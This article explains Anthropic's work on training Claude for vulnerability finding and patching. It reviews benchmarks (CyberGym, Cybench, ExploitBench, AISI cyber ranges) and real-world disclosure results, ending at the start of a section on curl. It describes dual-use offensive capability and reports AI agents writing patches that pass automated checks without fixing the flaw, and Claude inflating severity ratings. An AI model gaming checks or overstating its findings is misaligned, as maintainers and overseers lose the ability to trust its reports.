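# Anthropic's "Building AI for cyber defenders": training and deploying Claude to find and fix software vulnerabilities

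## What Anthropic set out to do for cyber defenders, and why

*Building AI for cyber defenders* is a research post about using AI to protect software. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published it on 29 September 2025 on the website of its Frontier Red Team, which studies what those models could do if misused. The copy on the company's main site is dated 3 October. In the post, Anthropic announced that it had deliberately worked to improve the ability of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find and fix security flaws. It also argued that AI had changed cybersecurity enough that defenders would need to adopt it to keep up with attackers.

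### The basic terms

Suppose a clinic lets patients book appointments online, using free software that many other clinics also use. Patients should see only their own bookings, but a programmer left out a check, so anyone who logs in can open a stranger's. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owners do not allow. A small program that uses the flaw to copy every patient's bookings is an exploit. A patch adds the check and still lets patients see their own bookings. Blocking everyone would also remove the flaw, but patients could no longer use the system. Because the software is open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse its code, its maintainer decides whether to accept the patch. The maintainer is the person responsible for the project, and is often a volunteer. After the patch is accepted, every clinic still has to install the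 new version.

Noticing the missing check takes the same skill whether the reader means to report it or to steal the records. A capability that serves both defence and attack is dual use, and most of the disagreement about AI in cybersecurity stems from that.

Real flaws can affect far more than a clinic. In 2021, a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used software component, put millions of systems at risk, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the AI policy institute IAPS. IAPS notes that for years, finding such flaws was slow and expensive because skilled people had to analyse and test code by hand. The shortage of skilled people held back both defenders and attackers.

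### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, Anthropic's reasoning runs like this:

1. AI models have become useful for cybersecurity work in practice, and not only in theory.
2. Attackers already use them.
3. Detecting and stopping misuse is necessary, but it does not scale well enough to be the main answer.
4. So the best response is to build AI that strengthens defenders, and to do so now.

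Anthropic offered evidence for its findings that the models are useful and that attackers use them. For the first, it cited a public competition, other AI companies' models that were discovering new vulnerabilities, and its own benchmark tests. For the second, it cited cases its staff had found and stopped on its own platform, including a data-extortion scheme and an espionage operation against telecommunications companies. These cases show that criminals and spies were using Claude, but not how common such use was, since Anthropic can see only its own customers.

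Anthropic writes that it thinks "the most scalable solution" is to equip the people who protect systems. This is a judgement, and the post has no figures on how much misuse Anthropic's detection catches or misses. There is still a decent case for the judgement, because a patched flaw is closed to every attacker, including those who would switch to another model if Anthropic banned them. But this holds only where somebody writes the patch and users install it. It also doesn't settle whether a model that is better at finding flaws helps the people fixing them more than the people exploiting them. Anthropic's conclusion depends on the model helping defenders more, which the post assumes.

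The urgency in the conclusion comes from Anthropic's claim that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", after which progress or usage could speed up sharply. The post's list of recent cases cannot establish a change in rate, and its only measurements over time are benchmark scores, one of which had doubled in about six months. Later counts of discovered vulnerabilities give the claim more support. According to IAPS, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reports of such discoveries stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 in open-source software around its release in February 2026, and Anthropic reported that its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious ones. These counts depend partly on how hard people look, and the biggest come from Anthropic itself, but effort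 alone probably doesn't explain so steep a rise. If anything, the post was early, since the jump came with models released months after Sonnet 4.5.

### What happened in the AI Cyber Challenge

The competition Anthropic cited was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that search code for vulnerabilities and write patches without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, drawing on the teams' code and the organisers' records. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. In the final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on real open-source projects containing 63 scored vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written for the contest. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000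 on language models.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rates at the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities, and teams supplied patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later went through the competition database and counted 25 real vulnerabilities, 12 of them with patches. Taesoo Kim, a professor on the winning team and later a co-author of the study, told Georgia Tech (2025) that the group had started out as "AI skeptics" and now believed in the potential of language models.

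It is harder to say how much the language models contributed to this. To find out, Zhang and colleagues tested the contest's flaws using fuzzing without a language model. Fuzzing is an older technique that feeds a program many varied inputs until one makes it misbehave. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs needed more carefully structured inputs. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the researchers attribute this advantage largely to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that presented a recent change to the code, which narrowed down where to look. Models could also work out from the source code what a complicated file format required, whereas random variation almost never produces a valid file.

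The scores are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to stability, since some systems stopped working partway through while the winner's kept running.

Patching went less well than finding flaws. The researchers gave the same flaws to two simpler coding agents, one of them an August 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Code, and asked experts to read the patches that had passed every automatic check. The experts found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the software did. For the top two teams in the contest, the share of wrong patches was between 16% and 21%.

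The competition supports a qualified version of Anthropic's first premise, that by the summer of 2025 language models combined with older tools and a good deal of engineering could find and fix flaws in real software at low cost. It does not show that a model could do so on its own, and it gives a reason to be careful with patches that nobody has read. DARPA had used the phrase "inflection point" in a headline seven weeks before Anthropic's post. Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, had given the finalists $350,000 in model credits, which the post does not mention. But DARPA ran the contest and published the results, so they do not depend on Anthropic's claims.

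### What Anthropic trained, and what it left alone

Before Sonnet 4.5, Claude models got better at capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately weak systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text, as a by-product of getting better at programming and reasoning. Anthropic wrote that it no longer wanted to rely on general progress to equip defenders, so it had a small research team work on improving Claude's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test for weaknesses in simulated versions of deployed infrastructure. The team "deliberately avoided" work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

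The word "clearly" matters here because attackers also begin by finding vulnerabilities. Testing infrastructure for weaknesses is even closer to attack, since the tester tries to break in with the owner's consent. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this overlap in the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. Anthropic described the abilities as potentially dual-use and said it had focused on discovery, patching and "basic penetration testing", which it thought would benefit defenders, "as opposed to dominantly offensive capabilities". It was judging who gains most from each skill, and no experiment in the post tests that judgment. Anthropic also argues in the post that such skills appear anyway as models get better in general. If so, holding back in training could not keep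 exploitation out of later models.

Anthropic disclosed very little about the training. It did not describe the data or the method, or say how much computing it used, and it described the team only as "small". Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a recipe for teaching a model to find flaws would also help attackers. The lack of a comparison with a Sonnet 4.5 trained without the extra security work is harder to excuse. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, at discovering vulnerabilities and at other security skills. Without the missing comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the security work and how much from the general progress that had produced all the earlier gains. On patching, Anthropic itself leaned towards general progress, writing that Claude develops such skills "as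 it generally improves".

Anthropic was more forthcoming about what the model could not do. It called many of the model's abilities "nascent" and said they did not yet match those of security professionals and established processes. Its patching research was preliminary, Claude was not yet a reliable author or reviewer of patches, and real security problems had consistently proved harder than the tests. In passages of the system card quoted by CyberScoop, the company reported a "critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out a cyber operation from beginning to end mostly by itself. Anthropic found that gap reassuring because it limited the harm an attacker could do with the model, but it also meant that defenders could not yet rely on the model to work unsupervised.

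Beyond its own tests, Anthropic cited companies that had tried the model early. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, said Sonnet 4.5 had cut the average time its AI agents took to process an incoming report by 44% and improved their accuracy by 25%. The security company CrowdStrike praised the model for inventing attack scenarios that help its staff study how attackers work. These are testimonials from business partners, with no explanation of how the improvements were measured, so they deserve less weight than the competition results.

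### From one model to a standing programme

Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 available to everyone, including attackers, with safeguards against misuse. Six months later, it took a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched on 7 April 2026, gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic judged that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and did not plan to make it generally available. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic had added a condition to its 2025 reasoning, that defenders should get the strongest tools first, an approach known as differential access.

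Anthropic widened access over the following months. When it expanded the programme, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such abilities. In August it made a successor model available through its security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Later that month it joined OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put at months. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

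Two days later, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which it describes as a long-term commitment. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) writes that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Finding flaws had become easier than ever, and the difficult part was now verifying and fixing them, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*.

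Both parts of the Mission deal with places where that difficulty is acute. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to eleven founding partners, including CrowdStrike, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, which protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, explains that the controllers and industrial networks in such places run for decades, and operators often cannot switch them off to install a patch, so known flaws can stay open for years. A model that is better at finding flaws does little to solve this problem. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot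 fix". Anthropic plans to begin with a small group of providers and learn which strategies work. Sabin notes that at the launch it was unclear who would pay for the computing, or how partners would test fixes without disrupting the utilities.

The other part, OSS Scanner, offers open-source projects free periodic scans, with an explanation of each flaw and suggested patches. It grew out of a review backlog, which Anthropic described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026): its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Some maintainers had asked for everything the model found, reviewed or not, so the scanner sends its reports without a human check, and Anthropic warns that they may contain mistakes. Projects that sign up get their results sooner but have to check them themselves. Johnson reports that the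 long-term goal is to automate most of the checking and patching as well.

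## Benchmark tests of finding and patching vulnerabilities

Anthropic's evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become more useful to defenders came mostly from two benchmarks built by outside researchers, Cybench and CyberGym, and from a small patching experiment of its own. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Newer models have surpassed the 2025 scores, but how the tests work still determines what a high score means for defenders.

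### Cybench

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions. The model works on a computer with standard security tools and solves a challenge by retrieving hidden text. Anthropic left out three challenges because of technical difficulties and ran the other 37. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of them within ten attempts each, compared with 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out in February 2025. Because the set is small, this difference amounts to about 15 challenges. Sonnet 4.5 also did better with one attempt per challenge than Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the gains were mostly on medium and hard challenges, which had taken the fastest human competitors more than 21 minutes.

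One challenge required Claude to extract malware from recorded network traffic and decrypt it. Claude took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour. Defenders do much the same work when they investigate a break-in. Many other challenges give points for breaking into a system, though, and none of the challenges gives points for repairing one.

### CyberGym

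*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects. For each one, the model receives the source code from before the fix and a written description of the flaw, including roughly where it is and what causes it. The model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. The researchers count a success only if the input crashes the program before the fix but not after it.

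This scoring is hard to fool, but it covers only memory-safety errors in C and C++ programs, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The missing permission check in the clinic's booking system would never appear in CyberGym, because showing a patient someone else's booking doesn't crash the program.

The best models in the original tests reproduced about 20% of the flaws. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% in one attempt, under the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw. Given 30 attempts and no such limit, it reproduced 66.7%, at about $45 a task. The extra attempts probably account for most of the rise, since attempts in the 30-attempt test cost $1.53 on average and successful ones $0.81, both below the $2 limit, according to Anthropic's system card. Some of the lead over the models on the leaderboard may also have come from Anthropic's setup, which let the model work with much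 more text than the CyberGym researchers had allowed. Anthropic thinks this is probably why the older Claude Sonnet 4 also scored higher in its tests than in theirs.

Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 4.5 discovered new vulnerabilities in 5% of cases in one attempt, and in over 33% of projects within 30. "New" here means that the model's input crashed the version in which developers had already fixed the described flaw. Such a crash can come from a different flaw, but Wang and colleagues found that some came from incomplete fixes. The patched version is also old, so developers may have since repaired any new flaw the model found. Anthropic reports in the system card that, with 30 attempts, newer models found fewer of these flaws than older ones, and attributes this to newer models being better at finding the flaw they were asked for. The figure is therefore a poor measure of discovery,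 because a model can lower it by following instructions.

### Why repeated attempts change the score

Success within k attempts is the share of tasks a model solves at least once when it may try each task k times. The measure suits vulnerability finding because it is easy to check whether an input crashes a program, so someone who runs a model 30 times can discard 29 failures and keep the one input that works. Anthropic argues that many runs better reflect what a motivated attacker or defender would do.

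If a model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's figure of just over 33% for 30 attempts suggests that success is concentrated on some targets. If every target had a 5% chance of success per attempt, 30 attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, of them. Suppose instead that a third of the targets had a 15% chance each and the rest had none. The average for one attempt would still be 5%, but 30 attempts would succeed on about 33% of the targets. The reproduction scores fit the same pattern. A third of the tasks remained unsolved after 30 attempts, whereas a 28.9% chance on every task would have led to practically all of them being solved.

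The calculation assumes that the "cases" in one of Anthropic's figures and the "projects" in the other are the same unit, which the company does not make clear. CyberGym has about eight flaws per project, so if Anthropic counted projects in the second figure, the two are not directly comparable. There is separate evidence that attempts are not independent. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a later benchmark, found that models which failed a task once overwhelmingly failed it again, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. Telling the model why it had failed raised the success rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. For a defender, thirty scans without a finding are therefore weak evidence that code is sound, since the model may keep missing the same flaw.

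### The patching experiment

Anthropic considered patching harder than finding vulnerabilities, because a patch has to remove the vulnerability without changing what the program is meant to do. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 vulnerabilities from CyberGym, with a description of each and information about what the program was doing when it crashed. Claude wrote patches and graded them against patches written by people. It judged 15% semantically equivalent to the human patches, meaning that they did the same thing even if the code looked different. Anthropic's staff read a sample of the highest-scoring patches and found that they worked identically to the patches developers had adopted.

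This grading can be too harsh, as Anthropic points out, because a flaw often has several correct fixes and a good patch may look nothing like the human one. It can also be too lenient, because Claude may overrate its own work or miss a small difference that matters when the program runs. The human patch may also be incomplete, so a patch that matches it may not fully fix the flaw. Staff read only the top-scoring patches, so they could catch some undeserved high grades but could not learn how many good patches had received low ones. The share of patches that worked could therefore be higher or lower than 15%. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run "a fully quantitative evaluation" of patching.

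### Tests that run the patches

Shi and colleagues, some of whom had also built CyberGym, ran the patches in CyberGym-E2E instead of comparing them. In the patch-only test, a model receives an input that crashes the program and a log of the crash. Its patch passes if the input no longer causes a crash and the developers' tests still succeed. In the end-to-end test, the model receives only the code and a working copy of the project, and has to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it.

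| Model | Patch only | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |

All four models had $10 and 90 minutes per task. The researchers tested the first two on 615 flaws and the other two on an enlarged set of 920. Removing the spending cap raised Opus 4.6's end-to-end score from 37.9% to 62.6%.

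Sonnet 4.5's 77.4% is far above the 15% in Anthropic's experiment. The grading method probably explains a good part of the gap, since Shi and colleagues conclude that grading by similarity would wrongly reject most valid fixes. It does not explain all of it, because the tasks differed and the model here could run the program and test its own work. Shi and colleagues' results also conflict with Anthropic's view that patching is the harder skill. The models could patch most of the flaws they were shown, but had much more trouble finding flaws unaided.

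AI agents' measured success at patching depends on how strictly the patches are checked. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks and checked each patch in stages. The top three agents passed more than 97% of the time when their patches were tested only on the original crashing input, and 75–82% of the time when they were tested on many related inputs. Only about half of the patches passed when the program also had to behave correctly on ordinary inputs and pass the project's tests.

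In one example from their study, a bad patch appeared to work but left the flaw in place. The flaw was in the part of mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, that translates a program before it runs. The crash happened later, in the part that runs the program, and the agent added a check there. This stopped the reported crash, but the translation was still wrong, so similar code could still crash and other programs could silently produce wrong results. This happened often. When developers had made their fix elsewhere, 64% of the patches by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still changed code on the path to the crash.

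Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was in a different place from the crash, so half is too pessimistic an estimate for ordinary flaws. But their result agrees with the expert review from the AI Cyber Challenge, which also found faulty patches that had passed every automatic check. Shi and colleagues found that only a small fraction of patches were shallow in this way, but they also advise treating AI-written patches as candidates for review.

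How much the models rely on memory is less clear, since the flaws and their fixes are public. In an earlier benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. For their new tasks, they moved old flaws into newer code and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would not fit. Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in end-to-end success between flaws disclosed before and after a model's training data ended. The two findings are compatible, because remembering a fix is little help to a model that must first find the flaw, and some resemblance is natural where the obvious repair is a one-line check.

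### Where the models stand at the end of 2026

Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that language models had gone from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 to over 85%. Because the best models now score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them well, and researchers have turned to harder tests, several of which directly measure how well models can carry out attacks.

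ExploitBench and ExploitGym test what a model can do beyond causing a crash, which is where CyberGym stops. A crash shows that a flaw is real and reachable but, as Anthropic explains, not that an attacker could do harm with it. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working exploit. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and its grading software checks for 16 capabilities, so a model gets credit for partial progress. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system, and varies the protections around each one to measure how much they slow a model down.

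OpenAI's Astra model got a perfect score on ExploitBench in the company's own testing, SecurityWeek reported in September 2026. The flaws that the benchmark uses are public, so models could draw on their training data, as its creators acknowledge in The Decoder. But in a separate test on more recent flaws, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to practise attack or defence. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps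 on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, modelled on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

Neither range had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported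 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The models ran with their safeguards switched off, there was still no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions limit what the result implies about using the public model to attack real companies. They do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed where its successors succeeded every time. Eight months earlier, no model was known to have finished even the weakly defended network. AISI had not yet reported a result for a Claude model on Zero Energy, and said it expected to test other companies' models.

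### How much of this measures defence

Most of these scores rise when a model gets better at finding or exploiting flaws. Anthropic had previously reported cyber test results to track danger. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, it said it now also wanted to measure skills that could help bring about a "defense-dominant" future. But Cybench and CyberGym measure the same abilities regardless of which skills Anthropic chooses to train. A model that scores higher on either could help attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first and most effectively.

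CyberGym is arguably a partly defensive test, because maintainers often receive a written report of a flaw with no input that demonstrates it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, so a model that does this quickly saves maintainers work. But an attacker can start from the same report and attack systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix.

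Better discovery helps defenders only if someone can deal with what the model finds. Anthropic set up OSS Scanner because of this difficulty. By 2 November 2026, the company knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had disclosed (Anthropic, 2026). A model's CyberGym score could rise from 85% to 100% without greatly increasing the number of patched vulnerabilities.

Patching benchmarks come closer to measuring what defenders need, although a patch that passes still has to reach users. Triage, checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious, has had less attention. The best evidence in the 2025 system card is a single example: Sonnet 4.5 spent about three hours developing a way to sort 197 crashes and picked out six strong candidates, a job Anthropic estimated would take a person between 1.5 and 10 days. Anthropic has also entered Claude in competitions where it must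 keep human attackers out of a network for several days as they adapt to what it does. None of the finding or exploitation benchmarks requires this kind of defense. Anthropic notes that the competitions also require the model to work under time pressure and follow a long-term strategy.

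## Results on real software: vulnerabilities found, reported and fixed

HackerOne's testimonial for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the earliest and weakest evidence from everyday use. HackerOne said it handled incoming reports faster and more accurately, but this does not show that anyone found or fixed more flaws. It gave no starting values for its 44% time saving, so we don't know how much time it saved in absolute terms. Anthropic also chose which customers to quote, so the post was unlikely to include one with disappointing results.

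In 2026, Anthropic began reporting large numbers of flaws in software that other people maintain. These reports were better evidence because the maintainers could publicly confirm or dispute them.

### Firefox

Claude Opus 4.5 had solved nearly all of the CyberGym benchmark, so Anthropic's researchers built a harder test from old flaws in the Firefox browser. The next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced many of these flaws, but they may have been in its training data. The researchers therefore had it search the current version of Firefox, where any flaw it found would be new (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

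The model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. The result is meaningful because Mozilla judged the severity itself and because Firefox was already one of the most thoroughly tested open-source projects.

Checking Claude's reports also took a good deal of human work. Claude reported its first flaw after twenty minutes, and three Anthropic researchers checked it before filing a report. By then, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including findings it had not checked. Anthropic sent 112 reports in all, and Mozilla's engineers had to sort them. About four in five were not among the 22 vulnerabilities. The engineers said they trusted the reports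 because each came with a small test case, a detailed demonstration and a candidate patch.

Anthropic reports that Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times the number found with Opus 4.6. This is little evidence of how much better the newer model is, because Anthropic's staff ran the earlier search for two weeks, whereas Mozilla ran the later one, and Anthropic does not say how long Mozilla's search lasted or how serious the flaws were. But Mozilla had fixed all 271, while most of the large totals Anthropic has published are for flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

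### What Glasswing's partners found

In May 2026, a month into Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had each found hundreds. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model had a lower false positive rate than human testers.

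It is unclear how many of the 10,000 the partners found. Anthropic credits the total to itself and the partners in one passage and to the partners alone in another. In Anthropic's separate scans of open-source projects, Mythos Preview had found 6,202 serious flaws by its own estimate.

Outsiders cannot count how many of the flaws these organisations fixed, because much of the code is private and a company need not announce each repair to its own product. Anthropic also withheld details, following the industry convention of waiting 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw. That is a good reason not to describe unpatched flaws, but partners could still publish the number they had fixed. One indirect sign of repair is that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into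 one release, although other AI tools may have contributed.

*Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how one participant, the Apache Software Foundation, scanned 230 code repositories in three days in August 2026 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The foundation reported few false positives and some critical flaws, each with a draft patch, but gave no totals. Before the scans, 75 project committees had written threat models, documents that state which users and inputs a program trusts and which boundaries it should protect. Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because Claude spent less effort rediscovering decisions the project had made on purpose.

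### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are easier to follow, because the company publishes a dashboard of what happened to the findings. These are the totals for 2 November 2026, covering the previous year:

| Stage | Findings | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
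| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported, under 2% of candidates |

A candidate is a flaw that Claude suspects but no one has checked yet. Six outside security firms triage the candidates by trying to reproduce each flaw, judging how serious it is and writing a report for the maintainer. Triage is slow. By 2 November, Claude had added almost 9,000 candidates to the total Anthropic gave in early October, while the firms had reviewed only about 400 more.

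Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out this way, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives, though it calls all 5,087 vulnerabilities in its headline. The other 1,862 had passed review and make up less than a third of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed. Some of the remaining confirmed findings were already known, but Anthropic writes that many real flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

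A finding counts as patched if maintainers released a fix after Anthropic sent its report. It counts even if the report did not prompt the fix or users have not installed the fix.

The patched share has grown since 22 May, when Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. The age of the reports no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably duplicates or mistakes, so the share of real flaws left open may be lower. Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can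 include only bugs that maintainers had patched.

### What the 94.2% measures

The true positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the security firms confirmed as real. It includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach or the project never promised to protect against that kind of misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms sometimes misjudge a finding, and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

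The rate also cannot be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample.

Claude is worse at judging how serious a flaw is than at recognising that one exists. By May, the reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings make it harder for volunteers to decide which report to open first.

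### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities and has followed Glasswing since April. In November he published a much harsher assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He puts the number of fixed flaws at 217, not 629, and calls the result "a staggering failure".

The 629 on the dashboard counts fixes that maintainers have released, whereas the 217 counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Each of the ledger's 7,349 entries begins as a code computed from the details of a finding, so anyone can check the details against the code once Anthropic publishes them. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. This delay probably accounts for much of the gap between the totals, although Anthropic does not reconcile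 them. Garrity had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard total was 421 and the ledger total 202, and suspected poor record-keeping. By November the dashboard total had risen by 208 and the ledger total by 15, so VulnCheck's finding that Anthropic had "fixed just 15 more" flaws in two months describes only the ledger.

VulnCheck also misreads the more than 1,650 duplicates it counted in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates do show that the number of candidates overstates the number of separate flaws. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which supports VulnCheck's worry about delay.

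VulnCheck searched public records and traced 442 CVE records (entries in the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. These make up about 0.5% of the CVE records published in 2026, and VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the flaws. It concludes that the warnings of danger at Glasswing's launch are not "adding up". But exploitation could be low either because the flaws are of little use to attackers or because defenders fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the programme.

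VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that customers need more than a raw list of flaws, just as Anthropic has one in reporting large discovery totals. VulnCheck's main complaint still holds after the correction, because 629 patches amount to less than 2% of the candidates. The percentage is low because of Anthropic's own backlog as well as the maintainers', since most candidates have never reached a maintainer.

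### The experience of one project

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. He has published his team's verdicts on Anthropic's findings, and these verdicts provide a useful check on the company's own account.

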